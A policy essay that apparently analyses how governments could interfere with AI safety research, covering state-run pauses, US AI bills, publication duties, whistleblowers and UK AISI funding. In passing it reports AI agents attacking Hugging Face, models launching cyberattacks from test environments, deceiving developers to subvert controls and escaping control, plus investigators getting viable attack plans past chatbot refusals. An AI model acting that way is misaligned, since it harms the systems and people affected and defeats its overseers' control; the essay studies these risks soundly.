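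AI Futures Project suggests that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then seek an international agreement. It expects slower American development to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Acting domestically first would be quicker than waiting for a treaty, but until China agreed to inspections, American officials would still fear losing the race, and the pressure on researchers would remain.

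Inspectors also need something to measure. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models changed over time and proposed this as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. Tracking it could give an early sign that a developer was breaking a speed limit on AI development. But outsiders would have to choose the test text and keep it secret, because a model predicts text more easily if that text was in its training data.

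Embedded evaluators would let people outside government do some of the checking. They could report both companies that broke the rules and officials who applied them unfairly. But there may not be enough evaluators. METR, Amodei's example of such a group, had 31 staff in a 2025 count, while six companies needing ten evaluators each would require 60. Access is also a problem. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that companies have not given evaluators everything an employee sees, partly to protect trade secrets. Hot Air, a conservative website, has raised the concern that people with financial ties to Anthropic would end up auditing the whole industry. Open recruitment and public funding would partly address this, but public funding would again make the evaluators depend on the state.

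### A pause that exempts a classified project

Suppose Congress passes a two-year pause that lets companies sell and study their existing models but not train stronger ones. The law exempts a classified project run by the Pentagon and the NSA, because officials fear that China will not stop. Such an exemption is easy to imagine, since most current proposals address companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA for offensive cyber operations, so private staff may already be working on state AI projects.

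Independent researchers would benefit at first. New models would no longer make university teams' results out of date before publication. Non-profit groups could improve their security and agree on common tests, and companies' safety teams would have time to repair weaknesses they previously had to leave for later.

After six months the project starts recruiting. Engineers who can no longer build new models at their companies are glad to join, and so are some evaluators, who reasonably believe that the most dangerous system most needs testing. If the project hired 100 of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count, the open field would lose about a sixth of its people. The recruits could no longer publish their main findings, and colleagues without American citizenship would probably not be able to join them. Companies with no new models to sell might also cut their safety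 teams, which are funded by revenue.

If the abilities of the project's models, measured on some agreed scale, double every six months, by the end of the second year they are 16 times their starting level, while the public models have not changed. A university team publishes a method for detecting deception that works on every model it can test. Scientists inside the project discover that the method fails on the project's models, but secrecy law bars them from warning the team. Embedded evaluators cannot help because they have access only to the companies.

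Outside researchers would then be more exposed to interference than before the pause. Someone who inferred what the project was doing from electricity use and job advertisements could be accused of revealing a state secret. Campaigners who wanted the pause to cover the project would be asking the government to give up its most valuable AI programme. A foreign agency that discovered the project might restart its own country's research or try to slow its rival through sabotage.

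The government could argue for the exemption on the grounds that a single project could protect its models better than several competing companies, apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep pace with a rival that was cheating. Barnett and Scher acknowledge the first two advantages in their analysis of a related scenario, a US national project in which the government races to control AI worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low under both the national project and an international halt. They rate the risks of war and loss of control as high under the project and low under a halt, and the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as high under the project and medium under a halt. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and their ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

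A better law could avoid much of this harm by applying the same capability limits to the state project. Security-cleared inspectors from outside the Pentagon and the NSA could check compliance, report violations to Congress and publish any safety finding that would not help an attacker. Congress could also make the companies' pause lapse if the government refused the inspectors entry. But this penalty for secrecy would restart the race, so lawmakers might hesitate to use it, and officials would know that.

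## Laws and institutions that could protect safety research

Much of the protection for safety research in the United States is informal. Developers voluntarily let CAISI test their models, the administration can replace CAISI's director at will, and no statute specifies what CAISI must publish. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give frontier model testing a legal basis. The sponsors mainly want to protect the public from dangerous models, and a law that does this well could still leave researchers exposed to interference from the officials who enforce it.

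### The three federal bills

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from developers, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft followed on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan set out a revised version in November. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

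All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much a developer must prove.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in early December | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate | Revision outlined |
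| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must meet | Government safety standards | Government approval before release | No binding federal standard |

The SAFE draft goes furthest, letting CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on development inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers would make evaluations matter much more. If a company needs a certain test score to train its next model, the company and its allies in government have a stronger motive to influence the tester.

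None of the bills makes the regulator independent of the president. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the regulator's head, an under secretary who would write the rules and license the outside testers (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues list no fixed term or protection from dismissal in their comparison of the bills. SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary, who issued the June order against Anthropic's models, the power to block a model. Its sponsors promise "due process", but much depends on how quickly a company or researcher could challenge an order.

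SAFE's emergency powers would also take effect before most of its new oversight. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. The July version of FRONTIER set a 180-day deadline for three sets of rules, including those for licensing testers.

Any of the bills would probably face a veto. Overriding one takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting could win majorities that large. He also suggests funding CAISSI through a bill the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence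 bill.

### A duty to publish

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam explains in *United States*. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

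The California law binds only companies, so it doesn't help a government scientist whose superiors want to withhold a report. A federal law could give CAISI a similar duty, for example by requiring it to announce immediately which models it has tested and to publish the results within 60 days of a model's release. CAISI could withhold attack instructions or details of an unrepaired flaw, but each exception would lapse unless a senior official renewed it in writing. The list of tested models would be useful even when results stayed secret, because outsiders would know that a report existed and could ask for it.

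The main drawback is that published scores can help attackers, and companies might share less while testing remains voluntary.

How a law defines an incident also affects what researchers and the public learn. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls is a "critical safety incident" only if this happens outside a designed evaluation and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion for evaluations gives developers less reason to avoid difficult tests, but it also means that the public may never hear of the earliest warnings. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order shutdowns, also excludes incidents in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test.

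### What Congress's auditors published

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, published the kind of finding that CAISI no longer seemed free to publish. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the GAO had tested the four most widely used chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) in the versions available to consumers that spring. All four at first refused to help plan an attack. Investigators eventually got what the GAO called viable plans from each, two for bombings and two for attacks on the electricity grid, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*.

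The GAO withheld its prompts and one detail that might have helped an attacker. It also labelled the chatbots A to D, so readers cannot tell which company's model produced which plan. The public learned of an alarming result without attackers getting instructions, which is roughly what a duty to publish with narrow exceptions should achieve.

The office's legal position helps explain why it could do this. Its head, the Comptroller General, has a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. A White House official who disliked the chatbot report could complain but had no authority over the people who wrote it. CAISI had no such protection when White House officials reportedly asked it to stop publishing five months earlier.

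The comparison has limits. The GAO used products that anyone could buy, so it had no confidential agreement with a developer to protect. It could not examine a model before release or with its safeguards removed, as CAISI does, and companies had launched newer models by the time it reported. Because it did not name the models, other researchers cannot check whether a particular company has fixed the problem. The GAO also cannot block a model, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove, such as the head of the GAO, may not exercise executive power.

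### Directors who are harder to dismiss

Congress could instead keep CAISI's director in the executive branch but set a fixed term of perhaps six years and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. Collin Burns lost the job after four days. Such a law would have required the White House to state a cause that a court could examine.

The Constitution limits how far Congress can protect CAISI's director from dismissal. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from firing the single head of a powerful regulator at will. In 2025 it allowed President Trump to keep dismissed members of two independent boards out of office while they fought their cases. But *Seila Law* also recognised an exception for lower-ranking officers with limited duties and no power to make policy. A director who only tests models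 and publishes results has a much better claim to that exception than one who can block a release or limit the growth of capabilities. The more power SAFE gives CAISI, the harder its director is to protect. Lawmakers could avoid this by leaving the tests to CAISI and giving someone else the power to act on the results.

A protected director might turn out to be incompetent or too close to industry, and voters would have to wait years for a replacement. The protection would also achieve little if officials could cut the centre's budget. In June the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill by Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorising funding only permits it, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a later budget.

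### Several testers with separate access

A single tester is easier to silence than several. If officials had a 30% chance of silencing any one of three testers, and silencing one didn't affect the chance of silencing the others, the chance of silencing all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. But if all three depend on the same company for access, and the company follows Washington's wishes, a single request to that company could stop them all, and the chance goes back to about 30%. UK AISI's reported exclusion from Mythos 5.1 shows how this could happen to an institute that no American official controls.

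Foreign institutes' work would be more secure if they had a legal right to access models. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, although an American export order could make it impossible for a company to obey both laws. Allies could also negotiate exemptions from such orders for each other's institutes in advance. But with more testers, a hostile state would have more places from which to steal unreleased results.

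Private auditors have a different weakness, because the company that pays them usually chooses them too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let developers pay auditors, provided the payment did not depend on the result. This would prevent developers from paying for a favourable result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. Licensing reduces this problem, but an official could delay renewing the licence of an auditor whose findings embarrassed the government.

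State laws give auditors a second source of authority. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind, but the revision would displace only weaker laws. Federal pressure can also stop a state bill before it passes. In February the White House told Utah's senators that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill, which then died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

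Evaluators embedded in a company would learn of a danger before other outsiders, because they could see models that only its staff use. SAFE would give this job to government employees. Schiff called in September for "truly independent" monitors in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Government evaluators could not lose their access by annoying the company, but their own department could order them to keep quiet. Private evaluators would be free of such orders but could lose their access. A mixed team, in which each side had its own right to report to Congress, would be harder to silence than either group alone. Companies would have to let more outsiders see their trade secrets, and evaluators who work beside the same engineers every day may come to share their view of the risks.

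### Whistleblowers, testers and foreign staff

Whistleblower law matters most for covert interference, which often becomes known only when an insider talks. Since 2012, federal law has protected US government employees who disclose the suppression of research, if they reasonably believe that it involves something serious, such as a crime or a substantial danger to public safety. A CAISI scientist who was told to suppress a dangerous result could rely on this law. But in 2025 President Trump dismissed both the head of the office that investigates such complaints and a member of the board that decides them. NSA staff are not covered by the ordinary law and have to use special channels, so when a test moves to the NSA, the people running it have less protection.

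Legal protection for company employees who raise safety concerns varies by state. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, but a company can take a serious risk with an AI model without breaking any law. California therefore protects some safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and Connecticut has passed narrower protections. The Utah bill would have let whistleblowers sue. At the federal level, the June draft that led to FRONTIER included whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Obernolte also has a separate whistleblower bill.

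A good whistleblower law would let employees tell a regulator or a congressional committee about pressure from officials as well as misconduct by their employer. Its main drawback would be less trust inside the company. Managers who fear disclosure may share bad results with fewer colleagues, which could keep those results from the safety teams that need to see them.

For outside testers, the equivalent protection is a safe harbour, a rule that nobody may sue, ban or prosecute a researcher who meets certain conditions. These might include reporting a flaw privately first, leaving other users' data alone and waiting for a repair before publishing. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to add a safe harbour for AI research to a bill on platform transparency, and to have the Pentagon's AI office run bounties for people who find safety flaws. Since 2022,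 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the anti-hacking law. A new attorney general could withdraw that policy, and it does not stop a company from closing a tester's account.

Criminals would claim to be researchers too. Requiring testers to register would make such claims easier to check, but would also give the government and the companies a list of their critics.

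Foreign staff need protection from suspicion based on nationality alone. The American security clearance system offers a partial model, since its criteria are public and people refused a clearance normally get written reasons and a chance to reply. AI companies could apply the same rules to access to model weights, judging each person's ties and conduct instead of excluding whole nationalities. However, this vetting takes months, and a foreign agency could study the criteria to prepare its recruits.

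### Cleared reviewers for secret work

Some results will stay classified whatever the law says about publication. Reviewers who have security clearances but do not work for the agencies can check these results on the public's behalf. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did this when it examined the NSA's secret collection of Americans' telephone records. In January 2014, the board reported publicly that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and should end. Congress ended bulk collection the following year.

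A similar board could examine the classified cyber benchmarks that the president ordered in June 2026. It could report publicly how many models the agencies had tested, whether the tests measured what officials claimed, and whether anyone had overruled the scientists. In 2014, NIST's outside reviewers addressed a related problem when they told the agency that it needed to be able to reject the NSA's advice.

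This arrangement is fragile. In January 2025 President Trump removed the privacy board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. Agencies also decide who gets a clearance, and courts rarely overrule them. Congress could reduce the danger by choosing some of the reviewers itself, but this would increase the risk of leaks. Reviewers would also have to give up some of their freedom to speak, since a scientist who has read secret results must be careful about everything they later publish on the subject.

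### Safeguards for a single state-run project

These protections would matter even more if one government project built the most capable models. Researchers could no longer take a warning to a rival company, and the agency running the project would also control most of the evidence about it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a small group that controls the most capable AI could use it to seize power. They recommend checking models for secret loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems, so that no leader or office has sole access.

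A law creating such a project could also limit its purposes and set an end date, after which it would need new approval from Congress. The head of safety could report to someone other than the project's director and have the power to halt a training run until an outside panel had reviewed the danger. Findings that would not help an attacker could go to university researchers after a fixed delay, unless the panel objected.

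Staff would also need a protected way to disagree. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists on the Manhattan Project signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the atomic bomb against Japan without first offering terms and a chance to surrender. They sent it through the project's chain of command, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagrees with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion", which goes to a panel of people who took no part in the decision. The employee can also ask the commission to make the record public. A secret AI project could use the same procedure and also send the opinions to cleared members of Congress, with a deadline for a written answer and a ban on reassigning or dismissing the author in the meantime.

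Such a procedure takes time. If a model's capabilities doubled every six months, a 30-day review would take up about a sixth of the time between doublings, and officials who feared a rival would press for exceptions. Staff may also hesitate to use the procedure if the people who decide their promotions can see who objected.

### Two protections and the events of June 2026

A legal duty to publish would probably have made the halt on CAISI's reports narrower. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so under a 60-day rule a report on any tests of it would have been due by 8 August. After that date, CAISI's staff could have refused a White House request for silence because complying would have broken the law. Officials could still have cited the president's order on classified benchmarks to withhold cyber results, but they would have found it harder to justify withholding results on biological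 risks or deception.

The duty to publish would have needed a means of enforcement. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal record and sue if an agency refuses, and a publication law could give the same right. Officials could have avoided publishing reports by telling CAISI to test fewer models, though the public list of tests would have revealed the decline. Outsiders would have noticed it even before June, because the detailed reports on new American models had already stopped.

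The second protection is in Anthropic's draft bill, which would require the government to get a judge's approval before stopping a model. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or officer could suspend a model.

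On Anthropic's account of the evidence, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have struggled to meet that test in June. But he had imposed a licence requirement, not a formal suspension. Unless the law explicitly covered export controls, the department could argue that it could still require a licence, and the outcome might have been the same.

Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill arguably leaves the government with less legal power to prevent a dangerous release than it has today. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so speed is a smaller problem than it seems. But a $1 billion threshold could exclude serious dangers that are still hard to measure, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold.

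SAFE takes nearly the opposite approach. Its emergency power would have let Lutnick stop both models for Americans and foreigners if he judged the danger serious and immediate, with a stronger legal basis than export law gave him. Researchers would then have lost access unless the order exempted them. Congress could write such an exemption into the law for the developer's own safety staff, CAISI and a published list of outside testers, including allied institutes, though this would give spies a few more ways to reach the models.

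## Are states the decisive threat to AI safety work?

Protecting safety research from governments takes money and political effort, and several of the bills now before Congress would also give officials more power over AI. How far to pursue these measures depends partly on how much of the danger to the research comes from governments. Companies also limit the research, and the problems it tries to solve may prove too hard for anyone. The British government, meanwhile, runs what Mint's *AI oversight* calls the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models.

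### When a threat is decisive

Here, safety work succeeds if reliable methods for controlling the most capable models exist before those models can cause a catastrophe, and developers use those methods. State interference is a decisive threat if the work would probably succeed without it and probably fail with it. States still fund research and regulate companies in both cases, so only the interference differs.

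Interference is decisive if it turns probable success into probable failure, for example by cutting the chance of success from 70% to 30%. A cut from 20% to 5% removes most of the chance of success, but it is not decisive because the work would probably have failed anyway. A cut from 90% to 60% is twice as large in percentage points, but it is not decisive either because the work would still probably succeed. A threat can therefore deserve a great deal of attention without being decisive. Several threats can be decisive at once, because success may need both cooperative companies and tolerant governments.

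Whether states are the decisive threat to AI safety work depends on how much interference one assumes. A government that imprisoned every safety researcher would obviously be the decisive threat, so the claim is worth testing only for the interference that the record makes likely over the next few years. People who reject the claim can argue that safety work would probably fail even if states left it alone, or that it could survive what states are likely to do.

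### What companies control

Companies decide who can test their unreleased models and often grant only partial access. UK AISI gets models before release, but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how developers trained them. The researchers can discover that a model behaves badly but may struggle to explain why. Private evaluators are in an even weaker position because developers can limit their access or drop them, as the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out.

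Companies also outbid governments for staff. UK AISI's employees, apart from senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House committee in July that CAISI faces the same difficulty, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

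Deadlines matter because thorough testing takes time and computing power. UK AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, needed about six hours in spring 2026 to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In July the institute warned that lower-budget tests may understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A company that gave testers only a few days could therefore get a reassuring result without hiding anything.

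The best argument that states are the decisive threat is that only a state can compel silence. A company can sue an evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but it cannot stop another laboratory from repeating the work on a rival's model. A government can classify the subject, imprison people who disclose it and forbid every company in its territory to help researchers. It can also act through companies. Leicht argues that American developers already go along with informal government requests because they fear harsher measures, so when a company refuses for what look like commercial reasons, an official may have asked it to. The British testers' loss of access to Mythos 5.1 may be an example.

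This reply is right about how powerful the state's tools are, but states have rarely used the strongest ones. The June order kept foreign testers away from Anthropic's new models for 18 days, whereas UK AISI lacks information about training throughout the year. Companies impose more of the everyday limits on safety work, though the limits imposed by states are the hardest to escape.

### Problems that may defeat researchers anyway

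UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in their November 2026 *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable models. They also believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter and reports that one reason for concern is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models.

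This paper comes from a group with public money, early access to models and a prime minister who listens to them. Few safety researchers work in better conditions. If this group cannot point to methods that will work, interference is unlikely to be the main reason.

The letter does not show that the problems are insoluble, because a lack of evidence that a method will work is not evidence that it will fail. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, but its red team says companies try to fix them and report back. Open-weight models are harder to fix, so Leicht calls for research into removing dangerous abilities in ways that are hard to undo.

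States can be the decisive threat to AI safety work only if the work would probably succeed without their interference. Suppose that researchers have a 60% chance of solving the technical problems in time if no state interferes, and that companies would then have a 70% chance of cooperating and using the solution. The chance of success without interference is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Interference could still do great harm, but it would not be decisive. If the two chances are equal, each must exceed about 71% for success to be more likely than failure.

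Supporters of the claim can object that the technical chance itself depends on governments. A state that rushes its companies to beat a rival leaves researchers less time, and one that classifies test results keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in them. If ending this interference raised the 60% to 80%, the chance of success would be 56%, and interference could be decisive. The objection is sound in principle, but that rise is hard to believe, because AI companies would still have strong commercial reasons to hurry if every government stopped interfering.

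Technical difficulty is therefore the strongest objection to the claim that states are the decisive threat. Interference still matters, because when the chance of success is small, halving it may be the worst thing a government can do to the field.

### What Britain pays for

When one state withholds support for AI safety work, another can sometimes provide it, and Britain is the main example. Published comparisons of British and American spending differ because they include different funds.

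UK AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate in The Star's report. CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as it did in each of the previous two years, so the British budget is almost nine times as large. The Associated Press gives a rougher figure, putting CAISI's budget at "about one-eighth" of UK AISI's. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six because it adds half of a two-year loan to CAISI's budget. The Star gives UK AISI's total government backing, £360 million, alongside CAISI's funding for one year, so a ratio of those two figures would be misleading.

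| Comparison | UK AISI | CAISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budgets | $88 million | $10 million | 8.8 |
| Annual budgets, counting the US loan | $88 million | $15 million | 5.9 |
| British total against one American year | $480 million | $10 million | 48 |

The £240 million that the institute received in 2025 is not an annual figure either. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists it as part of a settlement that set departments' budgets for several years.

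Staff estimates differ similarly. The 2025 count of the safety field listed 75 people at UK AISI and 10 at CAISI, a ratio of 7.5 to one. A year later, Transformer put the ratio at more than three to one. The 2025 count tried to include only people working on safety, and both institutes may have grown since. UK AISI now says its technical staff alone number more than 100.

The funding gap may widen. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would add £40 million a year. The House bill on CAISI would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide it.

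The British funding has produced results that outsiders can use. UK AISI has found weaknesses in recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, and in 2025 it published evidence that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. It also studies whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, and it gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. The work also carries risks. Leicht points out that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside the institute's test environments.

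The institute also funds researchers elsewhere. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as intended, announced its first 60 projects. It had £27 million, including partners' contributions, which was more than three and a half times CAISI's annual budget. A separate £5 million fund offers grants of up to £200,000 for work on subjects critical to British national security (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). Such conditions steer research towards the state's priorities, but they are public and applying is voluntary.

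When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, UK AISI had a much larger budget than its American counterpart, but it still depended on another country for access and could not test the model before release. A friendly state can replace grants and jobs lost elsewhere, but it can do much less about lost access to models.

### Intelligence links and the risk of capture

UK AISI works closely with the kind of agency that the 2023 forum posts warned about. Its interim director from September 2025, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and some of its staff come from the intelligence services. The institute also joined GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's laboratory in a new laboratory for AI security research, according to Security Matters. In February 2025 the technology secretary told a parliamentary committee that the institute's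 new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Kyle, 2025).

UK AISI's links with intelligence agencies have not stopped it from publishing. It released research throughout 2026, and Downing Street put the AI Security Institute (2026) letter online one day after the institute's directors dated it. CAISI, a civilian body inside a measurement agency, published less about new American models that year. Whether an institute can publish seems to depend more on the attitude of the politicians it answers to than on its links with intelligence agencies. But UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders can't tell whether everything it withholds would help an attacker.

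A friendly institute can also be captured later. When he took office in July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished UK AISI's parent department. Responsibility for the institute moved to a new office serving the prime minister and the cabinet (Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches*, 2026). Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random (Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*).

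In September Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and also security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The Taskforce exists partly to promote the use of AI, so it may dislike what her institute finds. Critics worried when CAISI's staff moved closer to the White House, and the same worry applies in London. But closeness to government can also help a safety body. Burnham, for example, quoted the directors' warning to a parliamentary committee the day after they wrote it.

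That warning is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because it did ministers little harm. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to reach an agreement on AI when Britain hosts its summit in 2027, and an alarming letter supports his case. Many of the institute's other findings are embarrassing for American or Chinese companies. The institute's independence would be tested more if it found a serious fault in a system a British ministry planned to buy, or in a company the government was backing. Such conflicts will become more likely, since the October budget gave another £140 million to the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies (Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026)).

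The budget could also change which dangers receive attention. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised protection from "hostile threats", a phrase that fits terrorists and foreign hackers better than a model that escapes its developer's control. But the same budget includes £40 million for a new unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, so ministers are still addressing that danger.

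### Whether reversals come in time

In 2023, a commenter on *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous* questioned the competence of intelligence agencies, and the same doubts apply to governments more broadly. The June order on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, and British testers regained early access to American models about six weeks after losing it. A court struck down some of the sanctions on Anthropic. About a month after other White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, Kratsios told Congress that it would benefit from more resources. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill on CAISI. Elections can also help, since the new Congress will have less reason to defend the administration. Britain's change of prime minister brought UK AISI more money.

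These reversals show that interference in a democracy is often temporary, but some came too late to undo its effects. The appeals court took 13 months to rule on the Californian research grants. Anthropic announced three Mythos models between April and September 2026. At that pace, if a court took 13 months to release a safety report, the developer would already have replaced the model it described more than once. CAISI had still not resumed publishing detailed reports on new American models by early December, six months after the reported request to stop.

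Reversals are also often partial, as Leicht warns. David Sacks's campaign against the executive order on cyber testing, for example, won only a short delay and a shorter review period. Leicht does not count on legislatures to correct the executive in a crisis. He cites the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in a hurry after the September 2001 attacks and which expanded executive power.

Leicht's most serious argument is that state control may become harder to reverse as AI improves. Unlike cryptography, frontier AI depends on chips and data centres that a government can watch, and on investors it can frighten. A government that controls the best models could also use them to monitor chips, find rival projects and stay ahead of them. If he is right, the quick reversals of 2026 are weak evidence that similar reversals would happen in 2030.

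This power may not grow so smoothly. The US government has generally adopted AI more slowly than private companies, and it needs the leading developers to stay in business. Leicht himself describes the government and developers as mutually dependent. Still, states would most plausibly become decisive in the way this argument describes, by gaining lasting control over who may study the best models. That would go far beyond the occasional bans and dismissals on record.

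### The price of distrusting governments

Even an accurate evaluation cannot prevent harm if the developer ignores it, and UK AISI cannot force developers to act on its findings. In the House of Commons in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach (Westminster Brief). Discovering this harm required no secret testing, but no one had both the power and the will to stop it early.

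Companies have admitted that they need outside help. In June Anthropic warned that the industry must build a "brake pedal" before AI systems can improve themselves without people (Isidore, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, 2026). A frontier developer's plan for federal law, published the same month, proposed a stronger CAISI that would measure such self-improvement. The plan would also have overridden state AI laws after writing parts of them into federal law (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind, but no company can bind its competitors by itself.

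Safety researchers who refuse to work with governments may therefore weaken safety work more than they protect it. They would leave official posts to people who care less about the dangers, and they would have nobody to enforce rules based on their findings. Refusing does the most damage if companies are the main obstacle, because only a law can force them to open their models to outsiders.

But an official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop an inconvenient test, so Leicht would divide the power among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. Two independent groups, Redwood Research and METR, examined what had gone wrong after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Leicht thinks many people would have trusted an intelligence agency less. If such groups become better at evaluations than the NSA, officials will find it harder to argue that only secret agencies understand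 the risks. But these groups also need access, which either a company must grant or a law must require.

Much of this disagreement is about two powers that a legislature can separate. It can authorize a regulator to block a model's release without also letting the regulator classify, delay or forbid research on the model. Opposing the power to restrict research is a reasonable response to the events of 2026, but if regulators couldn't block releases either, companies would decide whether anyone acts on what researchers find.

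### What each side would expect to see by 2028

By the end of 2028, several developments could make one side's position much harder to defend.

| Evidence | If states are decisive | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| US tests of American models | Still secret, with leaks revealing warnings that others needed | Public again, or similar to what independent testers found |
| Foreign institutes' access | Lost for months at Washington's request | Stable, or limited mainly by companies |
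| Safety methods | Methods that work, but that officials keep from other developers | No reliable methods, even where research is free |
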